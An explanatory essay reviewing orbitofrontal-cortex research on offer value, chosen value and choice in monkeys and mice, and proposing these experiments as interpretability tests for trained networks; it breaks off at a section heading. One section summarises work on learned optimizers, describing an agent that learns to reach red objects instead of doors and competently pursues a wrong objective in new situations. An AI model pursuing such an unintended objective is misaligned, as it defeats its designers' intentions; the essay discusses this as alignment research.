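# Offer value, chosen value and action selection in brains, and what they offer as tests for comparison inside trained networks

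## Choices, values and what would count as comparison

An economic choice is a choice between goods that depends on the chooser's preferences and has no externally correct answer, such as ordering fish rather than lamb from a menu. Neuroscientists study these choices by recording or disturbing activity in an animal's brain while the animal chooses. Much of this work concerns the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC), a region of the frontal lobe above the eyes. Related work concerns the basal ganglia, a group of nuclei deep in the brain that keep movements and other actions inhibited and release some of them. Researchers in both areas try to explain how a large number of cells, none of which makes a choice alone, can together select one alternative.

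Artificial intelligence researchers face a similar problem. An artificial neural network is a large mathematical function with numerical settings, called weights, that a training procedure adjusts until the function does some task well. Researchers can read every number inside a trained network and still not know whether it compares one course of action with another. Neuroscientists' experiments might provide tests, because neuroscientists also started without knowing whether brains make such comparisons, and they could observe far less of the system they were studying.

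### The juice-choice task

Most of the OFC work rests on one experiment, in which a monkey chooses between two juices. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* (Rustichini, Conen and colleagues, 2017) describes the procedure. The monkey sits in front of a monitor with its head restrained and looks at a point in the centre of the screen. Half a second later, two sets of coloured squares appear, one on each side. The colour shows the type of juice and the number of squares shows the amount. After another one to two seconds, the central point goes out and the monkey moves its eyes to a target beside one of the offers. It holds its gaze there for three quarters of a second and gets the juice. The amounts vary between trials, from zero to a maximum that the experimenters set at between 2 and 10 drops for the session. When one offer is zero, the monkey has a forced choice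 of the other.

The experimenters label the two juices A and B, with A being the one the monkey prefers when the amounts are equal. The informative trials offer unequal amounts, so the monkey has to trade quality against quantity. In one session that Rustichini and colleagues report, a drop of A was worth about 4.1 drops of B. The monkey usually chose six drops of B over one of A, and occasionally chose B when offered only three drops of it.

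Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, built a version for mice, with smells in place of squares. The odour indicates which juice is on offer, its concentration indicates the amount, and the mouse chooses by licking one of two spouts. Weak odours may be hard to make out, so the choices might have reflected trouble smelling the offers more than preference. To check this, they trained two mice with the code reversed, so that a stronger smell meant less juice, and those two chose much as the other 17 did.

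### From choices to relative value

To get a number for preference out of a session, researchers fit a curve to the choices:

P(choose B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−η (log(qB/qA) − log ρ)))

Here qA and qB are the amounts on offer, ρ is the value of one drop of A in drops of B, and η measures how consistently the animal chooses. When qB/qA equals ρ, the two logarithms cancel, the exponential equals 1 and the probability is one half. So ρ is the ratio of amounts at which the animal is indifferent. In practice, researchers write the curve's argument as a0 + a1 log(qB/qA), fit a0 and a1, and then compute ρ = exp(−a0/a1) and η = a1. The monkey studies mostly use a slightly different S-shaped curve, the cumulative normal distribution, in which ρ has the same meaning but η is on another scale.

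A little algebra shows what the function assumes. Write VA = ρ qA for the worth of the A offer and VB = qB for the worth of the B offer, both in drops of B. Then

P(choose B) = VB^η / (VA^η + VB^η)

and the choice depends only on the ratio of the two values. Suppose ρ = 3 and the monkey sees one drop of A against two of B. The values are 3 and 2. With η = 4 the monkey takes B on about 16% of such trials, and with η = 1 on 40%. Raise the B offer to four drops and the figures become 76% and 57%. At η = 0 the animal is tossing a coin, and as η grows the curve approaches a sharp step at the indifference point. Across 335 sessions with 19 mice, Kuwabara and colleagues found a mean ρ of 2.39 and a mean η of 1.19, which makes mice noisier choosers than monkeys.

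Rustichini and colleagues found that monkeys also took the worse offer on 8.7% of trials on average, with sessions ranging from 0 to 23%. Most of these errors lost the monkeys little value, since errors tend to happen when the offers are close in value. Overall, the monkeys lost about 5% of the difference in value between perfect and random choice. When Rustichini and colleagues halved η in a simulation, the loss rose to 15%.

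### Offer value, chosen value and the rest

Subjective value is how much a good is worth to the chooser, inferred from choices and expressed in units of one good, here drops of B. An offer value is the subjective value of one particular good on offer, whether or not the animal chooses it. The chosen value is the subjective value of the good the animal chooses, whichever it is. The chosen good is the identity of that good, called "chosen juice" in the monkey literature. *Neuronal origins of choice variability in economic decisions* (Padoa-Schioppa, 2013) describes OFC neurons whose activity follows each of the last three.

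With ρ = 3 and a chooser that always takes the better offer, three trials look like this:

| Offer | Offer value A | Offer value B | Chosen good | Chosen value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A:2B | 3 | 2 | A | 3 |
| 1A:4B | 3 | 4 | B | 4 |
| 2A:4B | 6 | 4 | A | 6 |

Only the amount of B changes between the first row and the second, so offer value A stays at 3 while the other three variables change. Between the second and the third, only the amount of A changes, so offer value B stays the same. The first and third rows have the same ratio of amounts, so the choice function gives them the same probability and the chosen good is A in both, but every value in the third row is double that in the first.

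So the variables differ, but they are also strongly correlated. The chosen value always equals one of the two offer values, and raising either offer tends to raise it. Over these three rows, chosen value has a correlation of 0.94 with offer value A and 0.76 with offer value B, where 1 would be perfect correlation. On these trials, a neuron that tracked only offer value A would look like a chosen-value neuron. The sum of the two offers (5, 7 and 10) also rises with the chosen value, so an apparent chosen-value signal might reflect only the total value of the juice offered.

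Adding more offer types weakens the correlations between task variables but does not remove them. If two variables correlate across trials, a neuron that encodes only one can appear to encode both. In *The Laminar Organization of a Decision Circuit in Orbitofrontal Cortex*, Livi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore first compute how strongly the variables correlate by design, then judge any overlap in the mouse neurons' signals against that baseline.

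An animal's inconsistent choices also help experimenters tell signals about the offers from signals about the choice. Suppose a monkey is repeatedly offered 1A:4B and sometimes takes the single drop of A instead of the four drops of B. The offer values are 3 and 4 on every trial, but when the monkey takes A, the chosen good changes from B to A and the chosen value drops from 4 to 3. Experimenters can therefore sort the trials by choice and see which signals change. The same trials separate the chosen value from the larger offer value, which is 4 whatever the monkey does.

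Two more terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from reward. Action value is the expected future reward of one action, whether or not the agent takes it. State value is the expected future reward from a situation, given how the agent behaves in it. On a 1A:2B trial with A on the left, the action value is 3 for looking left and 2 for looking right. If the sides are swapped, the action values swap too, but the offer values stay with their juices. Experimenters shuffle the sides from trial to trial partly to separate these two kinds of value.

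The state value of the same trial is a single number. With η = 4 the monkey takes A about 84% of the time and B about 16%, so the state value is 0.84 × 3 + 0.16 × 2, or roughly 2.84 drops of B. For the other two rows it is 3.76 and 5.67. These figures are so close to the chosen values of 3, 4 and 6 that a careless analysis would confuse the two. But the state value alone isn't enough to work out which juice to pick. This matters for artificial agents because many have an output trained to predict state value. If a unit inside such an agent follows state value, that is evidence that the agent can predict how well things will go, but it doesn't show how the agent selects actions.

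### What choices cannot reveal

This reasoning is circular because choices supposedly maximise value, but behaviour provides no measure of value apart from the choices. Shi, Ballesta and colleagues (2022), in *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices*, note that economists in the standard neoclassical tradition accept this circularity, saying that people choose as if values drove them but taking no position on whether anyone computes a value. Even the 8.7% of "worse" choices are worse only relative to a ρ that comes from the same monkey's other choices.

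Shi and colleagues describe a case where this circularity is a problem. When two juices are offered one after the other, monkeys tend to choose the second. A juice may be worth more to the monkey when it comes second, in which case the monkey gets what it values most. Or the juice's worth may be the same and the bias may enter later, during comparison, in which case the monkey loses value. The choices are the same either way, so telling the two explanations apart requires a measurement inside the brain.

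That example assumes that choice has two stages, valuation and then comparison. Offer values belong to the first stage, while the chosen good and the chosen value emerge from the second. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa, 2022) describes any decision between two options as a comparison between two neural signals, which in economic choice represent the offer values.

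Researchers disagree about where in the brain this happens. Padoa-Schioppa and Conen (2017), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex*, argue that it happens in a circuit within the OFC, at least for choices between goods. Ballesta and colleagues list rival proposals, including the motor systems, a process spread over many areas, and shifts of visual attention. One of these rivals involves no explicit comparison of values, and this possibility carries over most directly to artificial networks.

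### Direct policies and comparing agents

A unit is a simple element of a network, loosely the counterpart of a neuron. It combines the numbers it receives and passes on a single number, called its activity. The hidden state is the list of activities, at a given moment, of all the units between the input and the output.

A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that researchers train to read a variable such as offer value A from the hidden state. A successful probe shows that the information is present, though the network may not use it. Ablation means removing or silencing units or connections to see what the network can no longer do, much like a lesion study in animals. Steering means adding a chosen vector, a list of numbers as long as the hidden state, to the network's internal activity to change what it does. The closest method in animal research is electrical stimulation.

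Suppose that a trained agent takes the better juice every time. It may have a direct policy, which maps situations straight to actions. In the extreme case, this is a lookup table with three entries: A for 1A:2B, B for 1A:4B, and A for 2A:4B. The table doesn't represent how much either juice is worth. Or the agent may have a comparison mechanism, a learned part that receives signals of the value of several alternatives and makes the choice depend on their relative size. The two agents make the same choices on these three offers, so those choices can't distinguish them.

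A new offer would distinguish an agent that compares values from the lookup table. Offered 3A:8B, the comparing agent weighs a value of 9 against 8 and picks A, while the table has no entry for that offer. But trained networks are rarely lookup tables. A network may have learned a boundary in the space of amounts, choosing B whenever the B squares outnumber the A squares by more than three to one, and it would also pick A.

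A harder test adds a third juice. The experimenter trains the agent on A against B and on B against C, where a drop of B is worth two of C, and then offers 1A:5C for the first time. An agent with a value for each juice picks A, because one drop of A is worth six drops of C and the offer contains only five. Success would be decent evidence of a common scale but not proof, because training can produce shortcuts that happen to give the right answer on the offers the experimenter tried.

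The border between the two kinds of agent is also unclear in places. Suppose a single unit takes the number of B squares and subtracts three times the number of A squares. The sign of the result gives the correct choice for every pair of amounts. One could call the subtracted term a signal of A's worth, or call the factor of three just a weight in a rule that links stimuli to responses. The most useful test is probably whether the network has a signal for A's worth that it uses in the same way whatever the alternative, C as well as B.

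### Why alignment researchers care

Alignment researchers work on getting AI systems to pursue what their designers intend. Their interest in how systems choose internally owes much to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. Whether a system is an optimizer therefore depends on its internal algorithm, not its behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but optimises nothing; its designer did the optimising. A network that acts well may be like the bottle cap, or training may have made it an optimizer with an objective that no programmer wrote down.

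Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the danger with a maze. During training every door is red, and the agent gets a reward for reaching a door. It may learn to reach doors or to reach red things, and nobody can see the difference while all the doors are red. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, an agent that learned to reach red things will navigate skilfully to the red objects instead of the doors. A direct policy can also go wrong in a new maze. The particular worry about a system that evaluates options is that it can competently pursue a wrong objective in situations that training never covered. Hubinger and colleagues assume that internal search is enough to produce coherent objectives, but they admit that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient.

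Besides comparing values, search requires generating candidates and, in most settings, predicting what each would lead to. In the juice task, the monkey has to do almost none of this additional work, because the experimenter puts exactly two candidates on the screen and the squares specify what each will bring. An agent in a maze is not given a list of routes, so researchers who found a comparison mechanism inside it would still have to show where the alternatives came from before calling it an optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. The final step of picking the highest-scoring output is weak evidence, because designers usually build it in regardless of what the network has learned. Failing to find comparison would not rule out search either, because an agent could generate plans one at a time and act on the first that scored above some threshold, without comparing plans with each other.

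## Recordings of neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex

In *Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex encode economic value*, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006) recorded single neurons in the central OFC, in and around area 13m, while monkeys chose between juices. Most later work on the OFC extends or disputes their findings. Neurons signal to one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes. An electrode beside a neuron detects these spikes, and the number per second is the neuron's firing rate.

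### Choosing among candidate variables

To work out what a neuron responds to, researchers divide each trial into time windows, such as the period just after the offers appear. They average the firing rate in each window over all trials with the same offers and the same choice, then test which task variable the averages follow. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad tested many variables, including the offer values, the chosen value, the chosen juice (which they called "taste"), the value of the juice the monkey passed up, and the difference and the sum of the two values. *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, 2011) reports that the offer values, chosen value and chosen juice explained the population's activity significantly better than the other variables did.

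How convincing this is depends on the offers. If a drop of A is worth three drops of B, and the only offers are 1A:2B, 1A:4B and 2A:4B, the chosen value and the total value have a correlation of 0.997, so no analysis could tell a chosen-value cell from a total-value cell. Adding 2A:1B helps separate them, because its chosen value is 6, the same as for 2A:4B, but its total value is 7 instead of 10. A researcher who looks for value signals in a trained agent needs offers like this one, and needs to fit the rival variables to every unit, not just the interesting ones. Even then, the variable that fits best is only the best of those tested.

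The three groups are similar in size. Shi and colleagues found 183 offer-value cells, 174 chosen-value cells and 160 chosen-juice cells in two monkeys. Some value cells fire more as the value rises and others fire less, so a search only for activity that rises with value would miss the second kind.

Padoa-Schioppa and Assad also found that these signals did not depend on where things were on the screen. A cell that followed the offer value of apple juice did so whether the juice was on the left or the right, and a chosen-value cell fired the same way whether the monkey had to look left or right to get the juice. They concluded that economic choice is essentially a choice between goods, not between actions. The same test is easy to run on an artificial agent by swapping the positions of the goods or the buttons that select them.

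The argument that the OFC makes the comparison, rather than just receiving its result, starts from the fact that both the inputs to the comparison and its results are found there. Shi and colleagues describe the three groups of cells as the building blocks of a decision circuit. Finding inputs and outputs close together in an artificial network would be a reason to look for a comparison mechanism between them, but it would not show that one exists, since a region could receive copies of both from elsewhere.

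### Value or amount

Within one session, the offer value of juice A is the number of drops of A multiplied by a constant. A cell whose firing tracked only the number of squares in A's colour would therefore look the same as an offer-value cell. Tuning to the offer value of one juice does not, by itself, show that a cell encodes subjective value rather than physical quantity.

Chosen-value cells allow a better test, because they respond to both juices. Suppose such a cell fires 2 more spikes per second for every extra drop of B when the monkey chooses B. If the cell follows subjective value and a drop of A is worth three of B, it should fire 6 more for every extra drop of A when the monkey chooses A. Dividing the slope for A by the slope for B gives the relative value of the juices without using the fitted choice curve. A cell that only counted drops would give a ratio of 1 whatever the monkey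 preferred. Shi and colleagues compared the neuronal and behavioural measures of relative value in 96 chosen-value cells and found that the two correlated strongly across sessions, confirming the 2006 result.

This is one of the more useful tests for artificial agents. A researcher can estimate from an agent's choices how much one good is worth in units of another, estimate the same number from the slopes of a unit's activity, and check whether the two estimates agree across several agents with different preferences. If every agent has the same preferences, agreement is much weaker evidence, because the ratio could come from some feature of the stimuli they share.

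Experiments that vary more than the amount of reward also provide evidence that OFC neurons encode value rather than the number of squares of one colour. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai review experiments in which the reward came after a delay, with some probability, or only after physical effort. In recordings by Roesch and Olson, OFC neurons responded in opposite directions to more juice and to a longer wait, as expected if both contributed to a single value. Watson and Platt let monkeys give up some juice to look at pictures of other monkeys, and OFC activity followed the value implied by that trade.

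The evidence was less clear in rodents. In the studies that Padoa-Schioppa and Cai cite, different groups of rat neurons responded to the amount of food and to the delay, and many neurons responded to location. Kuwabara and colleagues later found the three kinds of cell in mice using an odour version of the juice task, which suggests that differences between the tasks caused some of the disagreement.

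### Changing the alternatives

If a neuron signals the value of apple juice, its response to a given amount of apple juice should be the same whether the alternative is grape juice or water. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad reported in 2008 that OFC neurons typically have this property, called menu invariance. They mixed the pairs of juices within a session, so the monkey could not know before a trial which alternative it would face.

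Menu invariance means that a good's value does not depend on which other goods are offered. If values are menu invariant and the chooser always takes the good with the higher value, its choices must be transitive, so a chooser that prefers A to B and B to C will also prefer A to C. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai suggest that menu invariance explains why animals' choices are mostly transitive.

The reverse does not follow, because a network can choose transitively even if it contains units that fail the menu test. A unit whose activity is the value of A minus the value of the alternative fails the test, since its response to A changes with the alternative. Yet a network that took A whenever this unit was positive would choose transitively. The unit would also be good evidence of comparison if it received the two values as separate inputs. A menu test on a trained agent should therefore cover units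 at several points between input and output. If the agent compares values, one would expect a signal that ignores the alternative early on and a signal that depends on it later.

Xie and Padoa-Schioppa (2016), in *Neuronal Remapping and Circuit Persistence in Economic Decisions*, made a larger change by replacing the juices between one block of trials and the next. Offer-value cells then came to encode the value of a new juice. One chosen-juice cell fired more for choices of lemon Kool-Aid in the first block and for choices of grape juice in the second. Although the juices they represented changed, the cells kept their roles, so a chosen-juice cell remained a chosen-juice cell.

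This complicates the search for a single unit that represents apple juice in an artificial agent. A probe trained on one pair of goods may fail on the next pair because the units now represent different goods, even though the comparison mechanism is intact. Before concluding that the network has no general mechanism, a researcher could retrain the probe on the new pair and check whether the same units still play the same role.

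### Changing the range

A monkey, or a person, has to deal with values that differ enormously between situations. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai give the example of someone who chooses between ice creams and later between cars. Neurons have a limited range of firing rates, and OFC neurons deal with this by rescaling. If the values on offer run from zero to Vmax, the firing rate is roughly

r = r0 + Δr × V / Vmax

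where r0 is the rate at zero value and Δr is the span of rates available. When Vmax doubles, the slope halves. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai report that both offer-value and chosen-value cells do this, partly from one trial to the next, though full adaptation seems to need at least 10 to 20 trials.

Offer-value responses are close to linear, even though a curved response could transmit more information about the offers. In one session from Rustichini and colleagues, juice A came in amounts of 0, 1, 2 and 3 drops on 39, 169, 19 and 20 trials. A cell that transmitted as much information as possible about these offers would use most of its firing range between 0 and 1 drops, where most of the trials lie. Many sensory neurons do this with common stimuli. Across 447 offer-value responses, individual curves bent one way or the other, but on average they were almost straight and did not match the distribution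 of offers.

Rescaling creates a puzzle for any account in which the brain compares firing rates directly, because an experimenter could then produce any preference just by changing the range of offers. In an example from Rustichini and colleagues, A ranges from 0 to 2 drops and B from 0 to 5, and each group of cells uses its full range of activity. One drop of A and 2.5 drops of B each produce half of the maximum activity, so the monkey should be indifferent between them. If B's range increases to 10 drops, then after adaptation one drop of A produces the same activity as 5 drops of B, and the monkey should value A twice as highly relative to B.

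They tested this prediction in 220 sessions by halving or doubling the range of one juice midway. If the brain compared the rates as they stood, the ratio between the relative values in the two blocks would be 2. The measured ratio was 1.006. The monkeys' preferences did not budge, so some later stage must undo the rescaling. Rustichini and colleagues write the decision as the sign of

D = KA ΣwA,i rA,i − KB ΣwB,i rB,i

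with the firing rates measured from baseline, where each w is a cell's weight in the decision and KA and KB set how strongly each group drives the next stage. If KA and KB grow in proportion to the ranges, the factor of Vmax cancels and the preference stays put.

Range adaptation doesn't contradict menu invariance. Each group of offer-value cells adapts to the range of its own juice, so changing the alternative doesn't affect the response to apple juice as long as the range of apple juice stays the same. But adaptation does mean that firing rates from different contexts are not on one scale. The same problem arises when comparing activity across settings in an artificial network, where normalisation layers often rescale activity. If a unit's response to a good halves, the agent may value the good less, or the scale may have changed and a later layer may correct for it, so we need to look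 at the agent's choices to distinguish the two.

### Noise and choice

Near the indifference point, a monkey chooses inconsistently between the same two offers, and its neurons also fire a little differently each time the offers appear. This variation allows another test. If the choice depends on certain neurons, random variation in their firing should correlate with the choice. Because the offers are identical, the correlation cannot come from the stimuli.

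In 2013, Padoa-Schioppa tested whether fluctuations in the activity of orbitofrontal neurons were related to monkeys' choices between offers of nearly equal value. Offer-value cells are supposed to provide input to the decision, but the choices did not reflect fluctuations in their activity. The choices did correlate with the activity of chosen-juice cells before the offers appeared. These cells may sometimes start a trial biased towards one juice, which would matter when the offers are nearly equal. But activity left over from earlier trials could also produce this correlation. Monkeys show choice hysteresis, an effect of the previous choice on the present one, so the previous trial may affect both the cells' resting activity and the next choice without the activity causing the choice.

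Two other findings from the same recordings constrain theories of the comparison. After the offers appeared, the activity of chosen-juice cells reflected how difficult the decision was, but it did not look like a race in which the activity for each option climbs towards a fixed threshold. The activity of chosen-value cells overshot by an amount closely related to the difficulty. Padoa-Schioppa suggests that small trial-to-trial changes in the relative value of the juices may be the cause.

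Does the missing correlation rule out offer-value cells as the input? *Neuronal variability in orbitofrontal cortex during economic decisions* takes up that question. The 2015 paper uses a measure called choice probability, which is how often an ideal observer could guess the choice from one cell's activity on otherwise identical trials, with 0.5 being chance. For offer-value cells it is small. But a cell's choice probability depends on two things, its own weight in the decision and the noise it shares with other cells. For a decision based on a weighted sum of firing rates, the correlation between cell k's noise and the decision is

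ξk = (Cw)k / √(Ckk × wᵀCw)

where w is the list of weights and C is the matrix of noise covariances between cells. When ξk is small, the choice probability is about 0.5 + 0.45 ξk.

A made-up example shows how much the shared noise matters. Suppose 100 cells with equal weight are the only cells that make the decision. If their noise is independent, ξ is 0.1 for every cell and the choice probability is about 0.55, which is hard to detect. If every pair has a noise correlation of 0.1, ξ rises to 0.33 and the choice probability to 0.65. Another cell that has the same noise correlation with these 100 but no influence on the decision would have a choice probability of 0.64.

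So a cell may influence the choice even when this value is low, and a high value doesn't establish that it does. Padoa-Schioppa and Conen count correlations between choice and the fluctuations of all three cell groups as support for a decision circuit in the OFC. On those figures, the support looks modest to me, at least for the offer-value cells. Researchers can test influence more directly in an artificial agent. Many networks produce identical activity every time they get the same input, so the researcher has to add the noise, and can add it to one unit at a time. If the noise enters nowhere else, a change in the choice must come from that unit.

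### Offers one at a time

When two offers appear together, valuation and comparison happen almost at once. Shi and colleagues spread them out by mixing ordinary trials with trials in which the offers came one after the other, in 241 sessions. The same cells took part in both kinds of trial, but what they followed changed as the sequential trial went on:

| Cell group | After the first offer | After the second offer | After the juice |
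|---|---|---|---|
| Offer value A | value of A, if A came first | value of A, if A came second | value of A, if chosen |
| Chosen juice A | whether A is on the screen | whether A is on the screen | whether the monkey chose A |
| Chosen value | value of the first offer | value of the second offer | value of the chosen juice |

The bottom row is odd because the "chosen-value" cells follow the value of whatever is on the screen after the first offer, when the monkey has nothing to choose between. Their name fits what they do when both offers appear together, but their role seems to be broader. A label that a researcher gives to a unit in an artificial agent may also fit only what the unit does in the task used to label it.

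Monkeys chose less consistently when the offers came in sequence. Offer-value signals were also weaker on those trials. The cells' average firing was about the same, but their responses to low and high values differed less. The drop in consistency and the drop in this difference were correlated across sessions, at 0.2 or 0.3 depending on the method. Shi and colleagues conclude that the loss of accuracy arose at least partly during valuation.

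The monkeys' choices alone could not explain why they preferred whichever juice came second. If they valued a juice more when it came second, offer-value cells should have responded more strongly to it then, but across 128 cells they did not. The bias did correlate with activity in the other two groups of cells. Just before the second offer, chosen-juice cells for the juice about to appear fired less if the first offer had been valuable, as though the first offer had set a threshold for the second. The bias towards the second offer was weaker where this suppression was stronger. Shi and colleagues therefore attribute the bias to the comparison of the two offers.

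That conclusion rests on weak correlations. The correlation between suppression and bias was about 0.1 across 295 cells, which accounts for roughly 1% of the variation. Relative values read from chosen-value cells also rose and fell with the bias from session to session. On average, however, they hardly differed between the two orders, and Shi and colleagues say they have no clear interpretation for this. The absence of an effect in the offer-value cells is probably the stronger part of the argument.

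Another bias, which arose later still, made the monkeys favour their preferred juice more on sequential trials than on simultaneous ones. The relative value of the juices decoded from 52 chosen-value cells matched the one implied by the monkeys' choices on simultaneous trials, but was lower than the one implied by their choices on sequential trials. Shi and colleagues suggest that the monkeys had a "second thought", in which a monkey that hasn't decided, or has forgotten its decision by the time the targets appear, chooses the juice it generally prefers.

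For artificial agents, this suggests presenting the options one at a time and checking whether the value of each offer appears first, then a signal that depends on both values, then the choice. In a network that processes everything in one pass, the layer where a signal appears can stand in for time. The order can rule out a signal that appears after the choice as its cause, but it can't show that an earlier signal caused a later one.

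In another laboratory, Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues (2019), in *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making*, also showed monkeys two options in sequence. Many OFC neurons followed the difference in value once the second option appeared, although value difference was one of the variables not selected in the 2006 analysis. The findings may be compatible, since a chosen-juice cell that the first offer suppresses and the second offer excites would follow the difference for a while. When both offers are on the screen from the start, that phase could be too short, or too hard to separate from the outcome, to detect.

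### Areas with a chosen value but no offer values

The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, makes a good contrast with the OFC. *Neuronal activity in dorsal anterior cingulate cortex during economic choices* describes recordings from the same animals in the same task, in which the monkeys had to weigh the juice against the effort of the eye movement needed to get it. The share of neurons that responded to the task was very similar in the two areas.

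OFC neurons tracked offer values that took the cost into account. Cingulate neurons did not track offer values, whether the analysis defined the offers by juice, cost, position on the screen or position of the eye-movement target. They did track the chosen value, and continued to do so further into the delay before the movement than OFC neurons did. They also tracked the movement itself, which OFC neurons did not.

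Comparing two values requires both of them, so the cingulate holds a result of the decision without the inputs needed to produce it. The simplest explanation is that the comparison happens elsewhere and the cingulate uses the outcome, perhaps to prepare the movement. Offer values could still be present there in a form the analysis did not test for.

According to *Neuronal activity in the gustatory cortex during economic choice*, neurons in the gustatory cortex, which processes taste, represent the flavour, quantity and subjective value of the juice the monkey chooses, but do not systematically represent the values of the offers. Chosen-value signals appeared there shortly after the offers did, so an early chosen-value signal in a region is weak evidence that the choice takes place there.

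An artificial agent that predicts state value could mislead researchers in the same way, because parts of it that have no role in selecting the action could still carry signals close to the chosen value. Looking for the values of the options the agent did not take is slower but more informative.

### Specialised or mixed cells

Researchers usually assign each neuron to one of the groups described so far by finding the variable that best fits its firing. This method produces distinct groups even if the cells vary continuously. Suppose each neuron's firing is a × VA + b × VB, with a and b spread evenly over all possible values. Cells with a large a and a small b would be labelled "offer value A", and cells with similar a and b would be labelled "total value", even though there is no gap between the groups.

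Onken, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex*, tested whether the neurons form distinct groups by sorting them twice, once only by the similarity of their responses and once by the variables they encoded. If the cells form groups, the two sortings should agree, and in monkey OFC they agreed well enough for the researchers to call the representation categorical. Padoa-Schioppa co-wrote that paper, so it helps that Hirokawa, Vaughan and colleagues (2019), in *Frontal cortex neuron types categorically encode single decision variables*, independently reached a similar conclusion in rats. They also found that OFC neurons connected to the striatum, part of the basal ganglia, carried one particular variable, an integrated value.

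*Reliable population code for subjective economic value from heterogeneous neuronal signals* starts from the observation that value signals often differ from neuron to neuron. This could mean that single neurons are unreliable or that the code itself is heterogeneous. If the code is heterogeneous, researchers should analyze the population rather than single neurons.

Comparing two values does not require cells specialised for each one. If one cell fires in proportion to VA + VB and another in proportion to VA − VB, neither is an offer-value cell, but half the sum of their rates gives VA and half the difference gives VB. A later stage could therefore use both values. Specialised cells would make experiments easier, because silencing one group would remove one variable and leave the others. But failing to find specialised units in an artificial network is only weak evidence against separate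 value signals. The better test is whether a probe can read each value from the population when the other value changes, and whether later layers use the same combination of units as the probe.

### The case against value signals

In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex (or anywhere else in the brain)*, Hayden and Niv (2021) dispute the whole interpretation. They accept that many neurons' activity varies with subjective value as experimenters estimate it, but they doubt that the brain, by default, represents value on a common scale and uses it to choose. Animals might instead make many choices using rules of thumb that involve no values, or action policies that they learn directly. Value-like activity would then reflect something else that correlates with value.

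Shi and colleagues take nearly the opposite view of the same kind of data. They consider firing rates that rise linearly with values inferred from choices to be powerful evidence that choosing involves computing values.

Arousal and attention probably rise with the size of the expected reward, so a signal of either could be mistaken for a chosen-value signal. Neither explains why a cell would respond to the amount of apple juice and ignore the amount of grape juice offered with it. A response to the colour and number of squares would explain that, but not a chosen-value cell whose slopes for the two juices match the rate at which the monkey trades one for the other. A sceptic can still propose a different explanation for each group of cells, but this becomes less attractive as the list of tests grows.

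Direct policies are harder to rule out, because a rule that only weighs squares of one colour against squares of another could involve graded signals, one per juice, that look just like offer values. Even a network with random connections can contain units with such tuning. Claims about action-value neurons in the striatum have also faced statistical problems.

Tuning can show that a cell or population carries information about a variable, over the range of offers tested. With well-chosen offers, it can also show that the information concerns subjective value and not amount, location or movement, and when the information appears. It can't show that anything later in the system uses the information, or that the comparison happens where the signals are. Ballesta and colleagues acknowledge that the presence of the comparison's inputs and outputs in the OFC suggested that values are compared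 there, but that confirming it took electrical stimulation.

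## Stimulation, silencing and lesions of the orbitofrontal cortex

To find out whether an animal uses the value signals in its OFC, experimenters have to change those signals and see what happens to its choices. They can pass a small current through an electrode, which makes nearby neurons fire more. They can also silence a region temporarily with a drug or light, or study animals and people with permanent damage. Almost any of these will make choices worse, so how the choices change matters more than whether they change.

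### Why mixed cells make stimulation hard to interpret

Stimulation worked well in the middle temporal area, a visual region that processes motion. Neurons there form columns, and the cells in a column respond most strongly to the same direction of motion. A current of about 10 microamps (µA, millionths of an ampere) mostly affects one column and biases the monkey's judgement towards that column's direction. At 40 µA or more, the current spreads to columns that respond to other directions, and the monkey's judgements become less consistent.

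The OFC has no such columns. Cells for juice A sit next to cells for juice B, so a current excites both. Suppose a monkey is choosing between one drop of A and three drops of B, which it values equally, and the current adds the equivalent of half a drop of B to each offer. Both offers are now worth 3.5 drops of B, so the monkey is still indifferent. This is what one would expect if these cells contribute to the choice, so the lack of change does not show that they play no part in it.

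In *Values Encoded in Orbitofrontal Cortex Are Causal to Economic Choices*, Ballesta, Shi and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem in two ways. One was to present the offers at different times, and the other was to arrange the offers so that the same current would add more to the value of one juice than to the value of the other.

### Stimulating during one offer

In the first experiment, two monkeys saw the offers one after the other in the centre of the screen, for half a second each. On about half of the trials, chosen at random, the experimenters passed a current through the OFC during one of the offers. They applied the current during the same offer throughout a session, so they could compare trials with and without current from the same day.

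Stimulation at 100 µA or more during the first offer biased the monkeys towards the second (29 sessions). The same stimulation during the second offer biased them towards the first (25 sessions). The relative value of the juices did not change in either case. The bias was consistent across sessions but small. Ballesta and colleagues measure it with an extra term in the choice curve. In a session they present as representative, this term rose from 0.02 to 0.07. By their formula, that would take a monkey at the indifference point from choosing the second offer on about 51% of trials to about 53%.

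It is odd that the bias goes against the offer on the screen, because current makes neurons fire more, and more firing in most offer-value cells means more value. A referee raised this in the *Peer Review File* published with the paper, and Ballesta and colleagues responded with two possible explanations. One is that cells that are already firing fast respond less to extra input. With A on the screen, the A cells are already active, so the current adds more to B. The other is that strong currents "hijack" some cells, replacing their natural output with a fixed one. If a fraction ξ of the cells is hijacked while A is on the screen, and their output reads as a value VH, the monkey compares

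VA(1 − ξ) + ξVH with VB + ξVH

The VH terms cancel and A loses ξVA. If both offers are worth 3 and a tenth of the cells are hijacked, A ends up 0.3 below B.

Both explanations are plausible, but neither was a prediction. The referee also noted that a response that levels off fits badly with the nearly linear responses that the second experiment assumes. Ballesta and colleagues replied that strong currents may push cells beyond their normal range, but conceded that this was probably only part of the answer.

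### Raising one value more than the other

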